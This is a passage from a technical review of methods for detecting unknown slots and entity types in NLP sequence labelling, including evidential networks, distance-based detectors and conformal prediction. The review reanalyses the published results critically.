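A detector that flagged every word would probably have scored higher than Replace's 2.29%. The 220 unknown values in the 15% test contain at least 220 words, so flagging everything would score below 2.29% only if the 700 requests averaged more than 27 words each, and the album request has eight.

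Mask hides the title words, but the model still learns that a slot-like position after "play" can take the O label. Wu and colleagues argue that this remaining context misleads the detector. The placeholders may also do harm, because the model did worse on known slots under Mask than under Remove, even though Mask keeps more training requests.

Wu and colleagues prefer Remove because they think new slots appear gradually after a system goes into use. That makes sense for a function that nobody has asked for before. But if users were already asking for albums when the developers collected the training data, annotators without an album label would have marked the titles O. Replace imitates this situation, which also occurs in named-entity corpora, where O includes names that fit none of the categories. The good results therefore apply to slots absent from the training text and may not carry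 over to slots that are present but unlabelled.

### Thresholds and base rates

Wu and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best F1 on validation data that also contained the unknown slots. At 15% on Snips, the validation set has 210 values of these slots. A deployed system would have no such examples. This is a smaller advantage than Lee and colleagues' image detector got from tuning on foreign images, but F1 depends on the threshold, so the published values are still optimistic. The ranking of the detectors is more reliable, because all their thresholds were chosen in the same way.

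The F1 also rises as more slot types become unknown. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily distinguish new types from known ones when there are fewer known ones. A simpler explanation is that unknown tokens become more common, which raises the F1 even if the detector is no better at finding them. Suppose a detector always catches 60% of the unknown tokens and wrongly flags 3% of the others. Its F1 is 39% if 2% of the tokens are unknown and 58% if 6% are. Comparing the columns for 5%, 15% and 30% therefore doesn't show whether detection got easier.

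### Which slots the detector finds

Wu and colleagues also treated one Snips slot type at a time as unknown and published the five best and five worst results. Object_name, which holds titles of books, films and similar works, had the highest token F1, at 55.64%, and year had the lowest, at 10.24%. They note that the slots with better results tend to be more common and have more varied values, and they suggest that the detector works well with widely scattered features.

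Frequency may explain most of the difference. The published shares appear to be shares of the 700 test requests. If so, multiplying each share by 700 and by the slot's average length gives about 556 unknown tokens for Object_name and 24 for Year. The last column below shows the F1 of a hypothetical detector that catches half of the unknown tokens and raises 164 false alarms, whichever slot is unknown. The figure of 164 was chosen to match the result for Object_name.

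| Unknown slot | Share of requests | Average length | Token F1 | Span F1 | Imaginary detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object_name | 21.42% | 3.71 | 55.64% | 20.82% | 56% |
| TimeRange | 15.29% | 2.35 | 53.65% | 30.15% | 46% |
| Entity_name | 23.14% | 3.09 | 48.56% | 22.83% | 55% |
| Music_item | 14.86% | 1.05 | 46.23% | 34.59% | 33% |
| Artist | 15.29% | 2.05 | 45.26% | 26.36% | 44% |
| City | 8.57% | 1.32 | 18.72% | 15.85% | 28% |
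| Country | 6.29% | 1.57 | 14.19% | 11.11% | 26% |
| State | 5.54% | 1.10 | 13.55% | 10.83% | 19% |
| Best_rating | 6.14% | 1.00 | 11.04% | 11.04% | 19% |
| Year | 3.43% | 1.00 | 10.24% | 10.24% | 12% |

A detector equally good at every slot would produce much the same ranking. However, City and Country do worse than their frequency suggests, and Music_item does better.

Detection probably works poorly for cities and countries because they resemble slots that the model was trained on. When Wu and colleagues made City and State unknown together, the F1 rose to 29.33%. Part of that increase must come from the larger number of unknown tokens, since even the imaginary detector would reach 35%. The F1 rose more for TimeRange and Party_size_number, which both often contain numbers, from 53.65% and 33.44% separately to 71.27% together. If only one of them is unknown, the model can mistake it for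 the other.

### Finding the words but missing the boundaries

Span F1 is much lower than token F1 for most slots, because it counts only exact matches. On Snips at 5%, the Minimum rule had a token F1 of 46.97% and a span F1 of 31.67%. The gap was smaller on ATIS, where the Difference rule had 51.54% and 47.78%. Slot values average 1.83 words on Snips and 1.29 on ATIS, so there are fewer chances to match only part of an ATIS value.

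Wu and colleagues consider span F1 too strict for this task, because marking part of the title is enough if the detector is used to send requests with possible new slots to a human annotator. They therefore proposed restriction-oriented span evaluation (ROSE), which counts a span as found if the detector marks at least a chosen share of its words, regardless of any extra words it marks outside the span. For instance, a detector that marks "this my world by" has found three of the four title words, which is enough for ROSE-50% but not for ROSE-100%.

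A score that ignores extra words would reward a detector for flagging entire requests, so Wu and colleagues average it with the ordinary span F1. On Snips, the Minimum rule scored 40.39% on ROSE-100% and 41.00% on ROSE-50%. The stronger softmax baseline scored 33.74% and 35.46%.

Undoing the averaging shows which boundary errors matter. At 15% unknown slots, the setting described for ROSE, the Minimum rule had a span F1 of 32.19%. Its ROSE scores before averaging must then have been about 48.6% and 49.8%. Ignoring extra words raises the score by 16 points, and also accepting half-found spans adds only about one more. The detector's boundary errors therefore come mainly from flagging neighbouring words, which takes an annotator little effort to fix.

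### Errors with O, open-vocabulary slots and similar slots

Wu and colleagues grouped the errors of the Minimum rule on Snips at 5% by the label that the detector confused with NS. The numbers are shares of all the rule's errors.

| Error | O | Open-vocabulary slots | Other known slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged as NS | 17.79% | 18.84% | 9.07% |
| Unknown slot missed | 18.47% | 7.54% | 28.29% |

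More than a third of the errors involve the O label, split almost evenly between false alarms and misses. Many concern function words, such as prepositions and articles, which are usually labelled O but also occur in titles. In "when will paris by night aired", the detector found "paris" and "night" but labelled "by" as O. It also flagged O words near unknown slots. In "the workout playlist needs more chris cross", it found the artist but also flagged "more".

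An open-vocabulary slot, such as a title, can contain almost any words. In Wu and colleagues' error counts, tokens from known open-vocabulary slots wrongly flagged as novel make up 18.84% of the errors, while tokens from unknown slots mistaken for open-vocabulary ones make up 7.54%. The Minimum rule would be expected to produce this pattern because it applies the same distance threshold to every class, so a class with widely scattered features has more members beyond the threshold. However, Wu and colleagues write that the model often mistakes unknown slots for open-vocabulary ones and seldom does the reverse, which contradicts their counts.

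In the largest group of errors, the model labelled unknown slots as known ones. When the artist slot was unknown, for example, it labelled "kurt cobain" as a music genre. The detector can also wrongly flag a known slot next to an unknown one. In "what is the weather of east portal ks", the city slot was unknown, and the detector flagged the state abbreviation "ks" along with the city.

As remedies, Wu and colleagues suggest using a separate model to distinguish O from slots, and contrastive learning or prototype networks to distinguish similar slots from each other. Contrastive learning trains the network to place examples of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. A prototype network classifies an example by comparing it with a representative vector for each class.

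### Learning the new slots after detecting them

A system that only detects unknown slots will keep giving the same fallback reply. In *Novel Slot Detection with an Incremental Setting*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the model on the slots it had discovered, so that it could recognise them in later requests.

Their detector uses between 20 and 80 learned vectors, called queries, instead of softmax confidence or distances. Each query proposes a start word, an end word and a slot type. During training, an algorithm matches these proposals to the correct slots. A proposal that matches none can point to the end-of-sentence marker or give a span of words the type O, and training penalises errors on these two outputs less than others. At test time, a span of real words with the type O counts as a novel slot, so the method can recognise that a phrase looks like a slot without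 assigning it to a known type.

On Snips, this detector reached a span F1 of 39.49% at 5% and 40.72% at 15%, against 31.67% and 32.19% for the better distance rule. The result on ATIS is less clear. At 5%, Liang, Li and colleagues report 39.20% for their method and only about 10% for the distance detector, but Wu and colleagues had published 47.78% for the distance detector, which is higher than the new method's score. The two studies may have used different unknown types, and the slot type counts given for ATIS also differ. At 15%, the new method scored 61.71%, against 50.92% for the distance detector, the same figure that Wu and colleagues had published for it.

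The new method was better than the Minimum rule at finding new slots that resembled known ones. In a test with few new types, the new method had a span F1 of 20.52% when those types were similar to known ones and 16.76% when they were different. The Minimum rule reached 5.70% and 15.38%, respectively.

By itself, contrastive learning raised the average span F1 by only 0.4 points on Snips and 0.2 on ATIS, and at 10% on Snips it lowered the score from 31.16% to 29.23%. Adding random noise to the queries during training raised the averages by 3.4 and 0.4 points. Together, the two raised them by 5.5 and 2.5 points, so contrastive learning may be useful mainly when combined with the noise. The method is very sensitive to the number of queries and the weights in the training objective, which need tuning for each dataset.

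In the incremental test on Snips, new slot types arrived over five stages, and after the first stage the model labelled its own training data. Because such a model tends to forget old slots while it learns new ones, Liang, Li and colleagues stored up to 100 old requests and trained each new model to imitate the previous one. By the fifth stage, the model had an F1 of 41.75% on the slot types introduced so far, compared with 7.71% without these measures. However, its average F1 with all types weighted equally was only 22.73%, and it failed to recognise several types at all.

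### Sorting new slots into types

The NS label covers all unknown slots, so a developer still has to work out which phrases are albums and which are party sizes. In *A Survey of Ontology Expansion for Conversational Understanding*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) group methods by what the developer already knows about the new slots. Some methods need the slots' names and others need descriptions. Most prototype methods for slot filling need the names, which makes them unsuitable for discovering a slot that nobody has thought of.

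In *Actively Discovering New Slots for Task-oriented Conversation*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2023) call the Novel Slot Detection task oversimplified because it does not sort the new slots. They also argue that sequence labelling is a poor fit, since the set of labels is unknown in advance and one request can contain several slots. Their system collects candidate phrases with existing language tools. It then selects the most useful ones for a human to label and retrains a classifier on those labels.

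On ATIS, span F1 rose from 73.34% with 5% of the training data labelled to 87.96% with 21%. These scores are much higher than those for Novel Slot Detection, but the human labels include the new slots, and 54 of the 79 slot types already appear in the initial 5%.

The system chooses phrases for labelling by combining the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities with the similarity to the closest labelled example. It worked best when the softmax gap had a weight of 70% to 90%, and generally did poorly at 50% or less, so softmax uncertainty was more useful in this system than distance in feature space. This doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because an example can be useful to label without being novel.

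### Large language models

Large language models can both detect a new slot and name it. In *Generative Induction of Dialogue Task Schemas with Streaming Refinement and Simulated Interactions*, Finch, Josyula and Choi (2026) had a model read dialogues one after another and keep a list of slots. For each dialogue, the model fills the slots already on the list and adds a new one when an important value fits none of them. The system drops any slot that hasn't received a value in the last ten dialogues.

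The test used 300 simulated dialogues with 208 slots, which people had corrected by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reached a slot F1 of 69.2% with instructions alone. A much smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 66.8% after fine-tuning. The best method based on clustering feature vectors reached 46.2%. Slot F1 here measures how well the final list of slots matches the correct list, so it can't be compared with the F1 for marking words in a request.

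*Text-to-SQL Task-oriented Dialogue Ontology Construction* (2025) describes a related approach in which a language model builds a database whose tables and columns represent the topics and slots. The study reports that a system using these slots tracks dialogues about as well as one using the correct slots.

Large language models also do well at detecting whole requests that a system can't handle. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150, a collection of requests that either have one of 150 known purposes or fall outside that list. Without any training examples, Claude found 85.6% of the requests outside the list. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model similar to BERT, found 58.1%, despite training on examples of such requests. But RoBERTa was about 400 times faster and made fewer false alarms. The published recall and F1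 imply that about 98% of the requests it flagged were outside the list, compared with 84% for Claude. *Navigating the Unknown* (2025) uses small classifiers for known requests and a large language model to detect unfamiliar ones.

None of these studies had a language model mark the words of an unknown slot on Snips-NSD or ATIS-NSD. The results would be hard to interpret, because removing albums from the training requests doesn't remove them from the text the model was pretrained on. That text may also include the benchmark itself. When Finch and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to list the slots of MultiWOZ, a popular dialogue dataset, both listed all of them without being given any of the dialogues.

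## Unseen entity types and estimates of missing evidence

Like slot fillers, named-entity recognisers have trouble with entity types they weren't trained on, because softmax probabilities can't show that none of the known types fits. Evidential deep learning changes the output layer so that the network also estimates how much evidence supports its answer. Researchers adapted it to entity recognition in 2023 and tested it on Wikipedia text and on entity types held out of the training data.

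### How a network outputs evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax layer with one that outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. This number is the evidence for the class, and it works like a count of earlier observations. The evidence determines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its parameters are the evidence plus one:

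$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

The expected probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty $u$ are then

$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With no evidence, $S$ equals $K$, so the uncertainty $u$ is 1 and every class has the same probability. The uncertainty approaches 0 as evidence accumulates, whichever classes it supports. Later papers call $u$ vacuity.

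Here is an invented example with three classes.

| Token | Evidence for person, location, O | $S$ | Highest probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle", clearly a location | 0, 27, 0 | 30 | 93% | 0.10 |
| "Washington", a person or a place | 12, 12, 3 | 30 | 43% | 0.10 |
| An unfamiliar word | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 50% | 0.75 |

A detector based on the highest probability would flag "Washington" first, although the network has plenty of evidence about it. The uncertainty due to missing evidence is high only for the unfamiliar word.

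Softmax can't make this distinction because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 91%, and so do 14, 11 and 11. If the network instead converts each raw score $x$ to evidence with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, the first case has a total evidence of 6.6 and an uncertainty of 0.31, while the second has a total evidence of 36 and an uncertainty of 0.08.

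Training rewards evidence for the correct class, and a penalty pulls the evidence for all other classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the result by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classifies it as a 2 with high probability between 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rises sharply from about 50 degrees.

However, the training data contain no foreign inputs, so the training objective does not force the network to assign them low evidence. Whether the network does so depends on how it happens to generalise.

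### Evidence from class densities

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, try to solve this problem by limiting the total amount of evidence. They had found that Prior Networks, which also output Dirichlet parameters, could become more confident as inputs moved away from the training data, unless training included suitable out-of-distribution examples.

The Posterior Network, which they tested on images and sensor readings, first maps an input to a short feature vector $z$. It then estimates how densely the training items of each class $c$ surround that point, and multiplies this class density by the number of training items $N_c$:

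$$e_c(z) = N_c \cdot p(z \mid c)$$

A density integrates to one over the feature space, so the evidence for each class totals $N_c$. If most of it lies near the training data, little remains elsewhere.

This makes the method a learned relative of class-conditional distance. If each class density were Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, the evidence would be a simple function of the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance $d_c$:

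$$\log e_c(z) = \log N_c - \tfrac12 d_c^2(z) + \text{constant}$$

In the earlier example with class centres at $(-4,0)$ and $(4,0)$, if each class has 1,000 training items, the total evidence is 159 at a class centre but about 0.1 at the empty midpoint, where the uncertainty is 0.95. The uncertainty is 0.97 at $(8,0)$ and $(4,4)$. All three points, each four standard deviations from the nearest centre, therefore look out-of-distribution, as they do under the class-conditional distance.

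The Posterior Network differs from the image detector of Lee and colleagues partly in using normalizing flows, which build a complicated density by applying learned transformations to a simple one. Classes therefore don't need to be Gaussian. Mixtures of Gaussians also worked reasonably well, but flows generally did better.

The factor $N_c$ also gives large classes more evidence. With Gaussian classes, a token three standard deviations from the centre of one class gets as much evidence as a token at the centre of a class one-ninetieth the size. An unknown name whose features lie near ordinary O tokens could therefore get a lot of evidence.

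The most important difference is probably that the Posterior Network learns its features and densities together, whereas class-conditional distance always uses an already trained network, whose features were never trained to form compact classes. Charpentier and colleagues tested this on sensor readings with two of the eleven classes held out. The complete method reached an AUPR of 88.7% for detecting familiar items rather than foreign ones, compared with 71.8% when they fitted the densities to an already trained network and 40.6% for dropout.

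### Two extra losses for entity recognition

Zhang and colleagues identified two obstacles to evidential learning in entity recognition. Only 16.8% of the words in CoNLL-2003 belong to entities, so training concentrates on the non-entity label, O, and leaves even ordinary entities with high uncertainty. The training objective also doesn't account for unfamiliar words. Their system, E-NER, adds one loss term for each problem.

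The importance-weighted loss multiplies a word's classification loss by $1-b$, where $b = e_y/S$ is the network's belief in the correct class $y$. For "Seattle" in the example above, the belief in the location class is 27/30, so the weight is 0.1. If the unfamiliar word is a person, the belief in the person class is 1/4 and the weight is 0.75. The loss emphasises entities only because they tend to be harder to classify, so a difficult O word also gets a large weight.

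The uncertainty loss applies to words that the network classifies wrongly during training:

$$L = -\lambda \sum_{\text{wrong words}} \log u$$

The loss term is zero if every misclassified word has an uncertainty of 1, and each misclassified word with an uncertainty of 0.1 adds $2.3\lambda$. During the tagger's training, $\lambda$ rises from 0.01 to 1 so that the network learns to classify first. The words it still misclassifies substitute for the missing foreign examples, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficult training words are not the same as real foreign data.

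One experiment used CoNLL-2003 for training and the WikiGold test set as out-of-distribution data. WikiGold consists of Wikipedia text and has the same four entity types as CoNLL-2003, so the experiment tests domain shift without new entity types.

| Recogniser | Output | Right against wrong | Wrong Wikipedia against right newswire |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | Softmax | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| BERT tagger | Plain evidential | 69.3% | 76.7% |
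| BERT tagger | E-NER | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Span-based | Softmax | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Span-based | Plain evidential | 62.0% | 79.2% |
| Span-based | E-NER | 67.6% | 82.4% |
| Generative | Softmax | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Generative | Plain evidential | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| Generative | E-NER | 82.2% | 84.7% |

Both columns give an AUROC. The first is for separating correct predictions from wrong ones by confidence, and the second is for separating wrong predictions on Wikipedia from correct predictions on newswire by uncertainty. Neither measures OOD detection as the tests on tweets did, because the second column leaves out Wikipedia entities that the model recognised correctly. An uncertainty score that rose only when the model made mistakes could do well in both columns without responding to the change of source.

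The extra losses mattered more than the switch from softmax to evidence. The plain evidential version improved the BERT tagger slightly and made the other two recognisers slightly worse. E-NER, which adds those losses, beat softmax in every row, by 9.5 points in the tagger's first column and 4.3 in its second. It helped much less with new words in the newswire data. The tagger's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions rose only from 81.2% to 82.0% on text with typing errors, and from 68.9% to 70.0% on a test set made up almost entirely of out-of-vocabulary entities.

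E-NER can help even when its label is wrong. In the sentence "Redesignated 65 Fighter Wing on 24 July 1943", the span-based recogniser labelled the organisation "Fighter Wing" as O with 99.2% confidence. E-NER also labelled it as O, but with 51.3% confidence and an uncertainty of 0.61, so a person checking uncertain output would have seen the error.

Zhang and colleagues also removed each loss in turn. Without the uncertainty loss, confidence matched accuracy less closely, and without the importance weights, F1 fell slightly. They did not report detection results for these versions, so it's unclear which loss produced the gains in the table.

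### Word-specific priors and evidence from neighbours

He, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Sequential Labeling via Uncertainty Transmission*, tested on entity types that were absent from training. The three datasets were MIT-Restaurant, with 8 entity types, and Movie-Simple and Movie-Complex, with 12 each. In each dataset, they held out the types with the fewest entities, but they don't state how many. Every text with a held-out entity went into the test set, along with a tenth of the other texts.

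This matches the Remove strategy in Novel Slot Detection, so the results may again overstate performance on types that appear in the training text without labels.

Their model, the Sequential Labeling Posterior Network (SLPN), changes how a token receives evidence. The original Posterior Network weights each class density by the size of the class. SLPN uses the history of the individual word:

$$e_{i,k} = N \cdot p(z_i \mid k) \cdot P(k \mid w_i)$$

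Here $z_i$ is the feature vector of token $i$, and $P(k \mid w_i)$ is the share of the word $w_i$'s training occurrences that belong to class $k$. If "Apple" occurred 200 times as an organisation and 800 times as a food, its shares are 0.2 and 0.8.

This may help to detect a familiar word in a new role. If "world" was always labelled O in training, it can receive evidence only for O, and it receives little if its features resemble those of a word in a title. But the same rule could cause false alarms. If "Jordan" appeared in training only as a person, the recogniser would have no evidence for the country, even though location is a known type. A word that never occurred in training has no shares, and He and colleagues give no rule for this case.

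SLPN then adds evidence from the rest of the sentence. An attention mechanism gives every token $j$ a weight $a_{ij}$ for its influence on token $i$:

$$e_i^{\text{total}} = e_i + \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

The vector $v_j$ is a transformed version of token $j$'s own evidence, and the weights for each token sum to one. A softplus function keeps every $v_j$ positive, so neighbours can only add evidence, although He et al. call this passing on uncertainty. A token's uncertainty is higher in an unfamiliar sentence because its neighbours add less evidence. Suppose that a token has 4 units of its own evidence and there are three classes. If the sentence adds 20 units, the uncertainty is 3/27, or 0.11. If it adds only 2, the uncertainty is 3/9, or 0.33.

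Removing the softplus function, which keeps the added evidence positive, lowered F1 on Movie-Simple from 83.4% to 67.0% and the AUROC for new entity types from 81.3% to 55.4%.

### Results on new entity types

He et al. scored whole entities because one wrong token can spoil an extracted name. Their test of OOD detection uses the annotated entities, including those the recogniser failed to extract. On MIT-Restaurant, SLPN missed 37% of the annotated entities, so the test took their boundaries from the annotation, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

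They computed up to five uncertainty measures and chose the best one for each method. Two, $K/S$ and $1/S$, always rank entities identically. The others are the entropy of the expected probabilities, the inverse of the highest probability, and dissonance, which is high when the evidence supports several classes about equally. Only three of the five can be computed for dropout, because it produces no evidence.

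The table gives the best AUROC for separating held-out entity types from known ones, followed by the F1 for entity recognition.

| Detector | Movie-Simple | F1 | MIT-Restaurant | F1 | Movie-Complex | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 72.64% | 83.94% | 64.26% | 74.60% | 50.75% | 72.51% |
| Posterior Network | 81.73% | 82.43% | 73.50% | 74.37% | 75.81% | 70.13% |
| E-NER | 84.20% | 70.63% | 76.67% | 69.08% | 86.43% | 67.21% |
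| SLPN | 81.29% | 83.37% | 75.13% | 74.65% | 87.39% | 70.97% |

All three evidential methods beat dropout on all three datasets. On Movie-Complex, dropout did no better than chance, while SLPN reached 87.39%. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results had little effect on this comparison, because total evidence was the best measure for every evidential method on every dataset.

SLPN also relied on the amount of evidence to perform well. When He and colleagues instead used the entropy of its class probabilities on Movie-Complex, its AUROC was only 55.35%. E-NER depended much less on this choice, with an AUROC of 82.65% for entropy and 86.43% for total evidence. E-NER's extra loss may explain the small gap, since it trains the network to produce little evidence, and hence nearly equal probabilities, wherever the network makes mistakes.

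E-NER had the highest AUROC on two datasets but recognised entities less well than dropout. Its F1 was 13.3 points lower on Movie-Simple and between 5 and 6 points lower on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues had found that E-NER raised the BERT tagger's F1 on newswire from 91.3% to 91.6%. The weaker F1 may therefore come from the datasets or from how He and colleagues configured E-NER, rather than from evidential training itself.

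SLPN's F1 was close to that of dropout. The benefit of passing evidence between tokens varied by dataset. The Posterior Network in this comparison already uses the word-specific shares, so it differs from SLPN only in lacking the attention step. Adding that step changed the AUROC by −0.4 points on Movie-Simple, +1.6 on MIT-Restaurant and +11.6 on Movie-Complex, and raised the AUPR on all three by 5.5 to 14.4 points.

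On MIT-Restaurant, the detectors rank very differently by AUROC than by AUPR. E-NER has the highest AUROC but the lowest AUPR, at 51.3%. Dropout has the lowest AUROC, yet its AUPR of 54.4% is second only to SLPN's 58.9%. All methods scored the same 6,174 annotated entities, so different base rates can't explain the change in ranking. Dropout must do comparatively well among the entities it ranks as most suspicious and badly further down the list.

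Class densities look more promising for tokens in these experiments than the class-conditional distance that failed on Sjögren and Trygg's tagger. But the Posterior Network learned its features for estimating class densities and also used each word's label history. He and colleagues did not test an ordinary class-conditional distance, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Later work also fitted Gaussian densities to the features of pretrained language models.

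### Entities with the wrong boundaries

A recogniser can also extract a span that isn't an entity, which He and colleagues call a wrong-span entity. For example, it might mark "Obama was" as a person in "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu". Because wrong spans have no correct type, known or new, they are excluded from the OOD test. He and colleagues run a second test for them, in which the detector should give wrong spans higher uncertainty than all annotated entities.

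The ranking reverses here. The table again gives each method's best AUROC.

| Detector | Movie-Simple | MIT-Restaurant | Movie-Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 79.96% | 72.32% | 73.41% |
| Posterior Network | 72.74% | 65.63% | 67.82% |
| E-NER | 59.11% | 41.27% | 59.48% |
| SLPN | 67.87% | 65.61% | 70.04% |

Dropout did best on all three datasets. E-NER, which did so well on new types, was worse than chance on MIT-Restaurant.

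This is likely because a wrong span often consists of familiar words. Evidence about "Obama" and "was" is plentiful, but the network's prediction of where the name ends may be uncertain. Repeated runs with dropout can then place the boundary differently. With a new entity type, every run can instead predict the same wrong type with high confidence.

SLPN's best scores also overstate how well it would work in use, because they come from different uncertainty measures. Total evidence works best for detecting new entity types, but for detecting wrong spans it gives SLPN an AUROC of only 60.60% on Movie-Simple and 51.34% on MIT-Restaurant. A system would therefore have to report two uncertainty scores to detect both well.

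Dropout's advantage is clear only in AUROC. On Movie-Simple, its best AUPR for wrong spans is 30.0%, against 30.1% for SLPN. On Movie-Complex, SLPN's AUPR is higher, at 35.9% against 32.0%, but each method is scored on detecting its own wrong spans, which make up 21.1% of the test for SLPN and 18.4% for dropout. If dropout had the same share of wrong spans as SLPN, its AUPR would be between 34.3% and 35.9%, about equal to SLPN's.

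He et al. average the results of the two tests, weighting the OOD test by the number of extracted entities that are correct and the other test by the number that are wrong spans. Most are correct, so the OOD test gets most of the weight. SLPN has the best combined AUROC on MIT-Restaurant and Movie-Complex, and the Posterior Network has the best on Movie-Simple.

### Confidence after a change of domain

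More recent work has focused on whether confidence still identifies mistakes when the text changes. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained two kinds of recogniser on about 1,000 sentences from company filings: a BERT tagger and Qwen2.5, a small generative language model that lists the entities and their types. They tested both on filings, financial news and general tweets, keeping only tweets whose entities all fitted the known types.

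The BERT tagger's F1 dropped from 70.3% on filings to 38.3% on news and 24.1% on tweets. The next table gives the AUROC for telling correct entities from wrong ones.

| Confidence score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger, softmax | 92.2% | 63.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 83.9% | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| Qwen, probability of the entity's words | 80.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
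| Qwen, probability of the type | 49.2% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen, agreement between five samples | 69.0% | 67.1% | 68.2% |

Softmax confidence predicted the tagger's errors very well on familiar text but poorly elsewhere. The probability that Qwen gave to the entity's words lost much less of its reliability on unfamiliar text. However, this version of Qwen recognised entities less well than the tagger on filings and news, and about equally well on tweets.

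The probability of the whole output hides the lower probabilities of the names, because most tokens in the list are brackets, quotation marks and other formatting, which the model predicts with near certainty in any domain. The blank symbol causes a similar problem in speech recognition.

The probability of the type was almost useless. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' uncertainty is about where an entity is, not what type it has. This is consistent with the tests by He and colleagues, where wrong spans were important, though none of the entities in Zheng and colleagues' study had a new type.

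Confidence helped identify which output to trust only when enough of the output was correct. On filings, Qwen made at least one mistake in 34.3% of sentences, but in less than 2% of the 40% with the highest confidence. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained a mistake, and no score could pick out a useful share of correct ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend checking for a severe change of domain before using confidence to filter individual predictions.

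### Prediction sets and their guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, rather than a single one, that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) applied it to part-of-speech tags. Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, extended it to the labels of a whole sentence. For "Sarah is from New York City", the set might include one labelling with "New York City" as the location and another with only "New York".

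The method needs labelled sentences that the recogniser did not train on. For each one, it calculates how poorly the correct labelling fits the model's prediction. With 99 such sentences and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th value, ranked from best fit to worst. For a new sentence, the method adds labellings to the set, starting with the most probable, until it reaches the threshold.

A ten-word sentence has about 3.5 billion possible labellings with nine tags, so the method searches only the 100 most probable. If these are not enough, it returns the set of all possible labellings, which is valid but useless. Sentence length and language affect how often the sets contain the correct answer, so Singer and colleagues calculate separate thresholds for different lengths and languages. *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Conformal Prediction* (Singer, Pazdernik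 and Sengupta, 2026), a conference paper on the same approach, reports that the sets consistently reached the target on three benchmarks.

The guarantee of conformal prediction requires that new sentences be exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, which in practice means that they come from the same source. It no longer holds when a newswire recogniser is applied to tweets. With a new entity type, even the set of all labellings the model can produce excludes the correct one, because the model has no tag for that type. Conformal prediction therefore still needs an OOD detector to check whether its guarantee applies.

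Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, shows that a threshold can have a different effect on new text. The study set thresholds on CoNLL-2003 for a system that recognises entities, links them to a knowledge base and assigns them more detailed types. With a separate 90% target for each step, the recognition step accepted 64.8% of sentences from a Twitter dataset and 59.0% of those from Wikipedia.

Kotte calls these shares coverage, but the recognition score uses the probability of the predicted tag, whether or not that tag is correct. The score is one minus the softmax confidence of the least certain token. The results don't measure accuracy, but they show how softmax confidence performs as a sentence-level OOD detector. The score flagged 35% of the tweets and 41% of the Wikipedia sentences, compared with at most 13.5% of the familiar sentences.

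Kotte's own method applies one threshold to the largest score across all the steps. It covered 100% of sentences from both Twitter and Wikipedia, which Kotte presents as robustness to distribution shift. With this score, however, 100% coverage means that the system accepted every sentence, including any it labelled wrongly.

A confidence threshold chosen in one domain may also be too lenient or too strict in another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that large language models were underconfident when extracting entities from drug labels and overconfident when extracting them from radiology reports. A threshold chosen on drug labels would therefore accept too many errors in the reports, and one chosen on the reports would reject too many correct entities from the labels.

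## Pretrained taggers in several languages and the detection of their errors

A pretrained tagger starts from a language model such as BERT, unlike the part-of-speech taggers of 2016 and 2021. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, testing each on in-distribution and out-of-distribution text in three languages. Pretraining made Danish tweets much easier to detect as out-of-distribution. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several scores find the mistakes of a pretrained named-entity tagger. Distance to class centres was worse than softmax confidence at finding wrong labels.

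### Three languages and eight models

Ulmer and colleagues gave each language its own task.

| Language | Task | Familiar text | Foreign text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Purpose of a request | Voice commands with known purposes | Voice commands with other purposes |
| Danish | Named entities | News | Tweets |
| Finnish | Parts of speech | A general treebank | Hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry |

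The English task gives each request a single label, so only the Danish and Finnish tests involve sequence labelling.

Five of the eight models are LSTMs trained from scratch. One is a plain LSTM, and another keeps dropout on after training. The Bayesian LSTM learns a distribution over its weights, the ST-τ LSTM moves between a limited number of learned states, and the ensemble combines ten separately trained LSTMs.

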